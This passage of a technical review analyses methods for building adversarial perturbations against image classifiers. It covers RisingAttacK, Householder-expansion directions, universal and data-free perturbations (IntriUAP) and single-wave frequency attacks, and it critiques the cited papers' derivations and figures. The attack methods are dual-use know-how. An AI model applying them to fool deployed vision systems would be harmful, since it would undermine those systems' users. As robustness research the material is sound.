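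Any part of a perturbation outside the span of those rows adds length without helping to satisfy an inequality, so the shortest solution must be a combination of the right singular vectors with non-zero singular values. RisingAttacK solves for the coefficients, updates the image, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. Paniagua and colleagues cap each perturbation at its 99.5th percentile because the solutions often had a few extreme pixel values, which they suspect come from errors in the linear approximation.

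The published derivation solves for the coefficients by multiplying both sides of the inequalities by Uᵀ, which is invalid when Uᵀ has negative entries. Reversing the arbitrary sign of a singular vector can even change the solution. The argument that the shortest perturbation lies in the span doesn't depend on this step, but the coefficients may not be the best ones.

RisingAttacK still works well in most of the paper's tests, which used 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. With one target and 60 iterations on ResNet-50, it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with an average l2 norm of 0.61. QuadAttacK, an earlier method from the same group that searches in the space of hidden features, had the same success rate with a norm of 1.44. With 20 ordered targets, both succeeded about 83 per cent of the time, with norms of 3.7 for RisingAttacK and 10.1 for QuadAttacK. But with five targets on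 ViT-B, a vision transformer, RisingAttacK succeeded only 57 per cent of the time, against 99.8 per cent for QuadAttacK.

These results show that a small span of singular vectors, recomputed at each iteration, is enough to build short perturbations. They don't show that the perturbations come mostly from the leading vectors, because RisingAttacK can use every direction with a non-zero singular value. Weak directions may also be useful, since *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that near-zero singular values suppress the flow of gradients and that restoring those gradients makes attacks stronger. Part of the alignment between ordinary attacks and leading singular vectors may therefore come from how the attacks search, because every backward pass multiplies each direction by its singular value. The network's spectrum also matters. *On the Interaction of Compressibility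 and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that attacks concentrate on a few strong singular directions in a compressed network but spread over many in an ordinary one.

### Seven directions without an input gradient

All the methods so far differentiate the network with respect to the image. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) instead compute a small set of sensitive directions from the network's weights and its hidden values for the image.

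Their starting point is an unusual way to write the ReLU. For a vector z of hidden values, the ReLU gives (z + |z|)/2, where |z| has the same entries with any minus signs removed. Since z and |z| have the same length, a reflection can turn one into the other. This reflection has the form I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length one along z − |z|. Substituting it for the absolute value gives

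ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ) z

For z = (2, −1, −2), v is (0, 1, 2)/√5 up to sign, and I − vvᵀ removes the component (0, −1, −2), leaving (2, 0, 0). The usual diagonal matrix D gives the same result by setting two units to zero separately. In a wide layer, D might set hundreds of units to zero, but I − vvᵀ still removes only one direction, so it differs from the identity by a matrix of rank one.

Making this substitution at every ReLU layer of a network and multiplying out the product gives the low-rank Householder expansion. One part of it is the product of all the weight matrices with no ReLUs, which is the same for every image. The rest depends on the image, and in a network with L layers its rank is at most L − 1. Its input directions lie in the span of

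W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ v_ℓ for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

where v_ℓ is the removed direction at layer ℓ. To compute one of these vectors, take the negative part of the hidden values at layer ℓ and multiply it back through the transposed weights, ignoring the ReLUs along the way.

The expansion reproduces the network's output at the image, but its matrix is generally not the Jacobian there. In the example above, a tiny change to the second entry of z does not change the ReLU's output, because that unit is inactive. But the matrix I − vvᵀ maps a change of (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.8, −0.4). The directions from the expansion are therefore not the Jacobian's right singular vectors, and only experiments can show whether attacks use them.

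Johnson and Rim tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST with 99.48 per cent accuracy. They rewrote its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window, as ReLUs, using the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The resulting network had seven ReLU layers and so gave seven directions in the 784-dimensional image space. They then attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, limiting each perturbation's l2 norm to 10 per cent of the image's own. The attack succeeded on 28.01 per cent of the test images. Removing each perturbation's component in the seven-dimensional subspace cut the success rate to 9.20 per cent, while removing its component in a random seven-dimensional subspace cut it to 25.42 per cent.

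Removing the special subspace undid about two thirds of the successful attacks, against 9 per cent for a random one. The subspace clearly matters, but the test doesn't measure how much of each perturbation lies in it. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1 per cent of a perturbation's squared length, so many of the attacks undone by removing one had probably only just crossed the boundary, and losing even a modest component of such a perturbation is enough to restore the correct answer. A harder comparison would be with the nine-dimensional span of the gradients of score differences, since removing that would eliminate the whole first-order effect.

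Individually, the seven directions make weak attacks. Johnson and Rim moved each image forwards and backwards along each one, by 5 to 30 per cent of the image's length. They report a success rate of 7.79 per cent, against 1.88 per cent for random vectors. But 7.79 is the sum of the rates for six step sizes, so it may count some images more than once. The rate was 3.03 per cent at the largest step alone, and 0.64 per cent at the 10 per cent limit used for AutoAttack. AutoAttack's perturbations must therefore combine several of these directions or include others.

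The same construction gives a training method. For each direction on the input side, the expansion has a matching direction on the output side, which is a pattern of change in the ten scores. Johnson and Rim add random multiples of these patterns to the scores during training and penalize the network if its predicted class becomes less certain or changes. An epoch costs about as much as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the l2 limits again as fractions of the image's length:

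| Limit on the perturbation | Standard | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| l2, 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| l2, 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| l2, 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| l∞, 0.10 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that their method matches 3-step training up to an l2 limit of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. This is a weak test, because at 0.02 even the standard network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy and correctly classifies only 39 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the best defended network. At larger limits, which are more informative, the penalty improves greatly on standard training but falls well short of PGD training.

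Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to the expansion, which describes the network only near the original image and becomes inaccurate when a larger perturbation changes many active units. They also point out that the seven directions don't depend on the correct label, so the directions show which changes the network amplifies, not where the nearest class boundary lies. They used only MNIST and do not claim that such a small subspace would capture as much of the effect on higher-resolution images.

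## Do different images share the same vulnerable directions?

The attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one fixed perturbation can fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. If the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the shortest extra step that changes the predicted class, and adds this step to the perturbation. If the total is too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the size limit.

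They ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 new images. Across six networks, the fooling rate was between 82 and 90 per cent with an l2 limit of 2,000, and between 78 and 94 per cent with an l∞ limit of 10. At an l2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, on 85 per cent of images, while random perturbations fooled it on only 10 per cent.

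The class boundaries near different images must face in related directions, because otherwise the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to change the class of a typical image. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about a tenth as long. In theory, the length needed for a random perturbation is √n times the distance to the nearest boundary, where n is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, √n is about 388, which implies a typical distance of about 52. The universal perturbation is therefore nearly forty times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the class of a typical image.

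### The spectrum of boundary normals

The shortest perturbation that takes an image to a class boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. Scaled to length one, this perturbation is the boundary's unit normal at that point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the unit normals for many images as the columns of a matrix N and computed its singular values.

If all m images had the same normal, N would have a single non-zero singular value, √m. If the normals were unrelated, the singular values would be close together. For 10,000 random unit vectors in the 150,528 dimensions of ImageNet images, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives a range of 0.74 to 1.26. The singular values for CaffeNet fell much faster than those of random vectors, so the normals are strongly correlated.

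They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the 100 leading singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute N. This vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector from the whole image space.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a low-dimensional subspace probably contains most of the normals. But a rate of 38 per cent would be possible even if the 100 directions held only a tenth of the normals' squared length. A random vector of length 2,000 from their span would then have a typical component of 2,000 × √(0.1/100), or about 63, along an image's normal, and the typical distance to the boundary is only 52. About half of these components would have the wrong sign, but many of the others would be large enough to change the class. The experiment shows that these 100 directions are far more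 vulnerable than random ones, but it doesn't measure how much of each normal they contain.

### Best on average, but with which sign?

A short calculation explains why the leading singular vector of many gradients is a natural candidate for a universal perturbation. Let v be a direction of length one and g the input gradient at an image. To first order, a step along v changes the output at the rate g·v. The mean square of this rate over all images is

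mean of (g·v)² = vᵀ M v

where M is the AGOP, and its leading eigenvector maximizes this expression. The same calculation with unit normals instead of gradients gives every image equal weight. M is then N Nᵀ/m, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of N divided by m. They add up to 1, and the largest is the mean squared alignment between the normals and the best single direction.

However, squaring discards the sign, and a universal perturbation has to work with the same sign on most images. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the normals all lie along one line, so N has rank one and the leading eigenvalue of M is 1, the highest possible value. But a fixed perturbation moves every image the same way relative to the boundary, so it can change the answer only for images on one side. If each class has half of the images, the fooling rate can't exceed 50 per cent.

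A classifier with 1,000 classes can get around this limit. A perturbation that raises the score of one class closes the gap to that class at nearly every image at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations do push most images into a few dominant classes, although the algorithm doesn't choose any target class. They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space. (A later section examines the class information in such directions.)

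The mean of g·v keeps the sign of each term, and the direction that maximizes it is the mean gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a similar direction, the sum of the adversarial perturbations of all their images. It fooled CaffeNet much less often than a universal perturbation of similar length. The individual perturbations probably largely cancel because different images lie closest to different classes.

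### What can be proved about shared directions

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved lower bounds on the fooling rate of a subspace in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They study a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a score, and they attack only images with a positive score. An image counts as fooled if some perturbation in the subspace, of length ε or less, moves it into the other class. The perturbation can differ between images, so even in a one-dimensional subspace spanned by v, one image may be fooled by moving along v and another by moving along −v. The result therefore doesn't guarantee a universal perturbation with a fixed sign.

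The argument begins with the eigenvalues of M, computed from gradients scaled to length one. Let s be the sum of the k largest. This is the average share of a gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the k leading eigenvectors. If the average is high, few images can have a low share. For any α below √s, the part of the unit gradient inside the subspace is at least α long except on a fraction of images no larger than

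(1 − s)/(1 − α²)

The exceptions make up at most 13 per cent of images if s is 0.9 and α is 0.5, but they can make up 94 per cent if s is 0.1 and α is 0.2, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Dohmatob and colleagues make two more assumptions to derive a fooling rate from alignment. The gradient must have length at least β at most of the attacked images, and it must change by at most L times the distance moved. In the linear approximation, an image's distance to the boundary is f divided by the length of its gradient. If ε is at most αβ/L, a perturbation of length ε in the subspace fools every image for which this distance is at most αε/2, except those with weak alignment or a short gradient. With α = 0.5, the perturbation may have to be four times as long as this distance.

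The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the edge of a linear region, which violates the second assumption. Another of their theorems covers such networks by assuming instead that the gradient stays nearly constant within some distance of each image. Their experiments used two-layer networks on simulated data and a LeNet that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8. In every case, the largest eigenvalue was far above the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly as ε grew.

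One of the paper's two formulas for estimating the eigenvectors subtracts the mean gradient first. This removes exactly the part that images share with the same sign, which for a linear classifier would be the whole gradient.

They do prove one result for a perturbation with a fixed sign, but it requires the much less realistic assumption that the positive images are spread evenly over a region of finite size. If the region is a ball in 784 dimensions, moving every point by a fifth of the radius in any one direction takes at least 98 per cent of them outside it, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. For a region whose radius is the length of an average ImageNet image, the theorem implies that random perturbations of 4 per cent of that length would fool more than 99.9 per cent of images on average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 10 per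 cent for perturbations of that size. Natural images are evidently not spread evenly over their decision regions, so this theorem doesn't explain the universal perturbations of real classifiers.

### Shared directions from attacks on 64 images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, computed an attack direction for each of 64 ImageNet images, scaled the directions to length one and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They then tested the matrix's leading right singular vector as a universal perturbation. Fooling rates were broadly similar whether the attack directions came from the loss gradient, the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool.

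We need to convert their perturbation lengths before comparing them with other results. They give 450 as the average length of an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, but an image with 150,528 such values can't be longer than 388. Their lengths therefore probably refer to images after the usual preprocessing, which divides pixel values by their standard deviation. If so, their norm of 32 corresponds to about 1,800 in the units of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

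At a norm of 32, the singular vector of the gradients had a fooling rate of 19 per cent on VGG-16, 21 per cent on VGG-19 and 16 per cent on ResNet-50. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did about as well when limited to the same 64 images, with rates of 20, 19 and 16 per cent.

Using more images improves the iterative algorithm but not the singular vectors. Kamath and colleagues found that singular vectors from 1,024 images were no better than those from 64, while the iterative algorithm reached a fooling rate of 84.5 per cent on VGG-19 with 10,000 images and a norm of 2,000. The leading singular vector can therefore be estimated from few images, but it is far from the best universal perturbation. It maximizes the mean squared effect of a very small step, whereas the fooling rate measures the share of images that change class after a much longer step with the same sign for every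 image.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the fooling rate. It contains the same fraction as the bound of Dohmatob and colleagues, with the leading eigenvalue in place of s, so it is useful only if one direction accounts for most of the attack directions' squared length. The proof uses only the absolute alignment between an image's attack and the singular vector, so the sign that fools the classifier can still differ from image to image.

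### Shared directions from hidden layers

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* searches for the perturbation that most changes a hidden layer's output, rather than the final scores. It stacks the layer's Jacobians at 64 images and uses the power method to compute a generalized singular vector of the stacked matrix. It limits the perturbation's l∞ norm and measures the change in the layer's output with the l10 norm, which depends mainly on the hidden units that change most.

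With an l∞ limit of 10, the best layer gave a fooling rate of 52 per cent on VGG-16, 60 per cent on VGG-19 and 44 per cent on ResNet-50. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56 per cent. Kamath and colleagues cite a rate of only 14 per cent for the iterative algorithm on VGG-19 with 64 images and the same limit.

Layers near the input generally gave better universal perturbations than later ones, plausibly because their Jacobians depend on fewer ReLU units and so vary less between images. The Jacobian of the first layer, before its ReLU, is the weight matrix W₁ for every image. For ResNet-50, the best layer listed is the first convolution. If that name refers to the layer's output before the ReLU, as it normally would, the perturbation was a singular vector of W₁ and did not depend on the images, yet it fooled the network on 44 per cent of them.

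But the size of the singular value predicts the fooling rate poorly. On VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 6,283 gave a rate of 50 per cent, while one with 1,166 gave 52 per cent. The two VGG networks also don't fit the paper's suggestion that networks with larger singular values overall are easier to fool. VGG-19 has the higher maximum fooling rate, but its singular values are only about half to two thirds of those of VGG-16 in the four layers that the paper lists for both.

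The singular values of a hidden layer's Jacobian are hard to compare because they depend on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, but it makes the singular values of the hidden layer's Jacobian ten times larger. The directions of the singular vectors stay the same.

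### Shared directions from the weights

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, constructed universal perturbations without any real images. Their method, IntriUAP, first computes the leading right singular vector vₖ of every linear layer. These layers include convolutions, dense layers and batch normalization, which only rescales and shifts values once training is over. Let δₖ be the change that the perturbation causes in the input of layer k. The method searches for a perturbation that maximizes

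|δ₁·v₁| + |δ₂·v₂| + …

within an l∞ limit of 10. It rewards a perturbation that reaches each layer with a large component along the direction that the layer stretches most.

The table compares the three approaches with the iterative algorithm. The rates for the gradients are not directly comparable with the others because an l∞ limit of 10 allows an l2 norm of up to 3,880.

| Source of the direction | Images used | Limit | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet |
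|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the input | 64 | l2, about 1,800 | 19% | 21% | 16% (ResNet-50) |
| Hidden-layer Jacobians | 64 | l∞, 10 | 52% | 60% | 44% (ResNet-50) |
| Singular vectors of the layers | None | l∞, 10 | 93% | 92% | 65% (ResNet-152) |
| Iterative algorithm | 10,000 | l∞, 10 | 78% | 78% | 84% (ResNet-152) |

IntriUAP had a fooling rate of 94 per cent on AlexNet but only 60 per cent on GoogLeNet. Among the methods in the paper's comparison that do use training images, the best reached 98 per cent on both VGG networks and 94 per cent on ResNet-152.

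### What success without images shows

The results for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are strong evidence that a shared vulnerable direction can be found from the weights alone. Yan and Tian's theoretical explanation is less complete. It relies on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which bounds how much a perturbation can grow. Neither this bound nor the definition of a leading singular vector implies that one perturbation can align with the leading singular vectors of all the layers. The perturbation that IntriUAP computes is a compromise between these vectors, and the paper doesn't report how closely it aligns with any one of them.

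The method needs a background input as well as the weight matrices, because the input determines which ReLU units are active and therefore how a perturbation travels through the network. Yan and Tian got their best results with the average ImageNet colour and a realistic range of pixel values. Replacing this background with uniform noise lowered the fooling rate from 93 to 80 per cent on VGG-16 and from 65 to 48 per cent on ResNet-152, but made little difference on AlexNet. So some knowledge of what images look like can help, although the method never uses a photograph.

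Access to all the layers matters more for some networks than for others. Yan and Tian repeated the search with only the first part of each network:

| Part of the network used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 81% | 41% | 58% | 74% |
| First 50% | 90% | 56% | 67% | 79% |
| First 75% | 93% | 60% | 91% | 91% |
| All | 94% | 60% | 93% | 92% |

They report in their abstract that using half of the layers reduces the success rate by only 4 per cent. That is true of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the rate falls by 26 percentage points on VGG-16 and 14 on VGG-19. The table still supports the idea that early layers account for much of the shared vulnerability, since using the first quarter of each network's layers is enough to fool it on 41 to 81 per cent of images.

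Yan and Tian could have tested the role of the singular vectors by replacing each leading vector with a lower or random one, or by simply maximizing the total change in each layer. Without such a test, we can't tell whether these particular vectors matter or whether any perturbation that strongly disturbs the early layers would work as well. Singular vectors are also not the only effective way to find a shared direction without photographs. Yan and Tian's comparison includes an earlier method, Cos-UAP, which uses artificial images and a loss based on cosine similarity. It reached 89 per cent on VGG-16, 87 per cent on VGG-19 and 65 per cent on ResNet-152, and its 88 per cent on GoogLeNet was far better than IntriUAP's result.

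Universal perturbations also transfer between networks with different weights. A perturbation that Yan and Tian computed from AlexNet fooled VGG-16 on 71 per cent of images, although one from VGG-16 fooled AlexNet on only 43 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than 53 per cent. The spectrum of one network therefore can't fully explain these directions, and training must give different networks similar sensitivities. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* suggests that these sensitivities come from edge detectors, which most image classifiers learn in their early layers. Some of its perturbations look very similar to the patterns that most activate such detectors.

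### How much do images need to share?

A matrix of gradients from many images can have full rank even if the images share a vulnerable direction. Suppose 1,000 unit gradients each have an alignment of 0.32 with one common direction and are otherwise random. In the image space of ImageNet, the matrix would almost certainly have a rank of 1,000. But the common direction would account for a tenth of the gradients' total squared length, so the stable rank would be only about 10. In the linear approximation, a step along the common direction with the right sign would change an image's predicted class if it were about three times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so. The leading singular values are therefore much more informative about shared directions than the rank is.

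The architecture also doesn't usefully limit the rank, because a ReLU network can have a different gradient in each of its many linear regions.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) reports that relatively few components explain 95 per cent of the variation in parameter gradients for MNIST and CIFAR. This does not show that images share vulnerable directions, because parameter gradients are derivatives with respect to the weights, not the pixels. They can be concentrated simply because the images resemble each other, even if the input gradients are not concentrated.

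A universal perturbation can have a high fooling rate even if the most vulnerable direction is almost entirely different for each image. A perturbation of length 2,000 only needs a component of about 52 along the normal to the decision boundary near a typical image, which is an alignment of 0.026. That is ten times the chance level of 0.0026, but it means that less than a thousandth of the perturbation's squared length lies along the normal. Replacing 52 with the average length of DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet, about 95 in the same units, gives an alignment of about 0.05. These figures ignore the curvature of the boundaries.

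Images also seem to share many vulnerable directions rather than one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on GoogLeNet five times with the images in different orders. The five perturbations looked similar, but no two had a normalized inner product above 0.1. Random vectors in a k-dimensional subspace typically have a normalized inner product of about 1/√k in magnitude, so a value of 0.1 would suggest about 100 dimensions. The algorithm doesn't draw its perturbations at random, so this is only a rough estimate of the shared subspace's size.

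Their attempt to remove the vulnerability also suggests that different images share vulnerable directions. They trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation still fooled the retrained network on 76 per cent of images, compared with 94 per cent before. They then computed ten new perturbations and repeated the procedure, but the fooling rate rose to 80 per cent. Either the ten perturbations covered only a small part of the shared subspace, or the network became vulnerable in new directions as it learned to resist the old ones.

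## Do perturbations lie along directions in which images hardly vary?

A classifier learns only from how its training images differ, so training doesn't make it more or less sensitive to a direction in which they never differ. Adversarial perturbations may therefore exploit sensitivity left over from initialization in directions where the images hardly vary.

### Weights that training never changes

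Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this idea. Their network has m hidden units and no biases, and it separates two classes by the sign of the score

N(x) = u₁ max(w₁·x, 0) + … + u_m max(w_m·x, 0)

Training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ. All the images lie in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space, with ℓ perpendicular directions left over outside it. For a training image xⱼ, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is some number cᵢⱼ times xⱼ. If p is perpendicular to every image, a gradient step with learning rate η changes p·wᵢ by

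−η Σⱼ cᵢⱼ (p·xⱼ) = 0

so p·wᵢ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

The input gradient at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, so it keeps a random part as well. The starting weights have variance 1/d, and the output weights uᵢ are fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. If k units are active, each of the gradient's ℓ coordinates outside the data has variance k/(md). The length of that part of the gradient is therefore about

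√(kℓ/(md))

Melamed and colleagues prove that the true length is very likely to be within a factor of √2 of this value when ℓ is large.

The formula gives a slope of 0.67 when half the units are active and 90 per cent of the directions lie outside the data. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values of size about 1, so its length is about 55. In the linear approximation, a step of length 3 outside the data would reduce a score of 2 to zero. Going from an image with a score of 2 to one 55 away with a score of −2 requires an average slope of only 0.07. The network is therefore much more sensitive outside the data than telling the classes apart requires.

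A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial perturbation, because the active units can change as the image moves. Melamed and colleagues also prove that one fixed direction can be used to flip the predicted class of every image in the subspace. This direction is the sum of the frozen parts of the wᵢ, each multiplied by the sign of its uᵢ. A long enough step flips the sign of the score if it goes against this direction for a positive score and along it for a negative one. Because the sign of the step depends on the predicted class, this is not quite a universal perturbation in the sense of the previous section.

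The second proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For images with 3,072 pixel values, this allows at most eight hidden units, even if nearly all directions lie outside the data. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a technical limitation of their proof. The result about the gradient has no such limit on the width.

### Removing the frozen part

If the frozen weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Dividing the starting weights by ten divides the part of the gradient outside the data subspace by ten. Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits projected onto their 32 leading principal components. They measured how far PGD had to move each of 200 points to change its predicted class.

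Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the data subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. The frozen weights were therefore not the only weakness in these networks.

Melamed and colleagues show that weight decay also shrinks the frozen part of the weights, since training on the data never restores it. As described earlier, weight decay at ordinary settings can remove almost all of the starting weights by the end of training. Most image classifiers are trained with weight decay and are still easy to fool, so frozen weights can't be the general explanation.

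Transfer between networks is also hard to explain this way. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) shows that if two networks start from different random weights, the parts of their gradients outside the data are nearly perpendicular. Their typical alignment is about 1/√ℓ, or 0.02 for ℓ = 2,800. To explain a text classifier's decisions, Melamed and Caruana therefore train several copies and look for words whose gradients agree, since agreement suggests that the data, not the starting weights, shaped the gradient. By the same reasoning, the universal perturbations that fool several image networks must mostly exploit something those networks learned or their architectures share.

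Convolutional layers cause a further difficulty because they apply the same kernel everywhere, so a pixel position that is always black has no weights of its own to freeze. A kernel stays frozen only along directions in which no patch of any training image has a nonzero component. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 values, and the patches in a large set of photographs almost certainly vary in all 27 directions. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutions and curved data sets to future work.

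### Principal components and the MNIST border

Real images don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, but a few principal components carry most of their variance. Melamed and colleagues report these counts:

| Data set | Pixel values | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

Training still changes the weights along a direction in which the images vary only slightly, but it does so slowly. The gradient of the weights along p is an average of cᵢⱼ(p·xⱼ), which can't exceed the typical size of cᵢⱼ times the typical size of p·xⱼ. If the images vary a thousandth as much along one direction as along another, this limit is a thousand times lower, while weight decay shrinks the weights at the same rate along both.

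The most direct early evidence on images came from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). They split each image into principal components and divided each coefficient by that component's standard deviation in clean images, a step called whitening. Adversarial images had unusually large coefficients for the low-variance components, and the variance of these coefficients was enough to detect the adversarial images.

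But whitening exaggerates any change in a low-variance direction. Suppose a perturbation moves an image by 0.01 along every component. This is a shift of only 0.002 standard deviations along a component where clean images have a standard deviation of 5, but 10 standard deviations along one where they have a standard deviation of 0.001. The perturbation is the same size in both directions, but only the second shift is noticeable. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) derives a detector from this effect, assuming that the perturbation has a fixed size and is independent of the image. Clean and adversarial images were indistinguishable in the leading components but clearly different in the last ones. These results show in which directions perturbations are easy to detect, but those directions need not contain most of a perturbation's length or the part of it that fools the classifier.

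Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the MNIST result to the border of the image. The border pixels are almost always zero in real digits, and the last principal components consist mainly of these pixels. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so even a faint grey mark at the border produces coefficients on them that no clean digit has. The detector did not work on CIFAR, whose photographs have no blank border.

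Carlini and Wagner also built adversarial images by changing only the leading principal components, and the detector missed them, so an attack doesn't need the low-variance components. The border pixels are still the best real example of Melamed and colleagues' theorem, since a dense network without weight decay would keep its random initial weights on those pixels.

Testing whether ordinary attacks favour low-variance directions would require comparing them with random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, 2,856 of the 3,072 principal components lie beyond the point at which cumulative variance reaches 95 per cent, and a random perturbation has on average 93 per cent of its squared length in them. An adversarial perturbation with the same share would be no more concentrated in low-variance directions than a random one, even though it would lie almost entirely outside the subspace that carries most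 of the variance.

### Principal components as waves

The principal components of photographs are roughly waves, for much the same reason that the singular vectors of convolutions are. Shifting a photograph slightly usually gives another plausible photograph, so the covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them. If it depended only on these, and the image wrapped around at its edges, multiplying by the covariance matrix would be a circular convolution. The matrix's eigenvectors, which are the principal components, would then be waves. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so low-frequency waves account for most of the variance.

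We can calculate this for a row of four pixels that wraps around. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and pixels two places apart have a correlation of 0.85. The table gives each pattern's share of the variance, along with its gain in the two simple convolutions from the earlier four-pixel example:

| Pattern | Share of the variance | Gain of the kernel (1, −1) | Gain of the kernel (1, 1) |
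|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | 91.25% | 0 | 2 |
| Middle wave (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3.75% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Middle wave (0, 1, 0, −1) | 3.75% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.25% | 2 | 0 |

Images vary least along the alternating pattern. The kernel (1, −1), a simple edge detector, amplifies this pattern more than any other, while (1, 1) removes it. The variance of the images along a pattern therefore doesn't determine how strongly a layer responds to it.

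Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how networks respond to single waves. They first extended the result about single convolutions to stacks of convolutions. If a stack has no ReLUs or strides, its right singular vectors can all be single waves with some mixture of colour channels, even with batch normalization. They then tested whether single waves could fool real networks, which have ReLUs.

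Their attack adds the same wave to every image, and the attacker chooses only its frequency. This doesn't require gradients, weights or class scores, because the attacker can try different frequencies and count how many predicted classes change. With an l∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, a single wave changed the predicted class of around 40 per cent of images for various architectures, and at a limit of 20 it changed around 70 per cent. The iterative algorithm in the previous section, which can choose every pixel separately, had fooling rates of 78 to 94 per cent on ImageNet at a limit of 10, roughly twice the single wave's rate.

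Tsuzuku and Sato measured the fooling rate for waves at each frequency and found that the networks were most sensitive to those in the middle of the range. Images vary least along the finest waves, so the most effective perturbations did not lie where images vary least. The networks apparently became sensitive to medium-scale patterns, in which photographs vary, though less than they do in overall brightness.

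These networks also retained very little of their starting weights. According to the appendix of *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, a starting learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries each update into later steps, which makes its total effect about ten times as large. These settings would shrink a frozen component to about two millionths of its original size, so any sensitivity to waves in this network must come from its architecture and what it learned.

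### Frequency and robustness

Networks might be easy to fool because they rely on fine detail, and robust networks might be harder to fool because they rely on coarser patterns. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) credit the first half of this idea to Yin and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that the adversarial perturbations of non-robust networks lie at high frequencies. Jere and colleagues liken that work to their own finding that adversarial training makes a network rely more on coarser approximations of an image. Tsuzuku and Sato's results complicate the link to high frequencies, because the single waves that fooled networks most effectively had medium frequencies.

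A correlation between frequency and robustness also doesn't show which causes the other. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks whose hidden features had been trained to match activity in the human visual system. Matching later visual areas made the networks more robust. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD and measured how the perturbations' squared length was distributed over frequencies.

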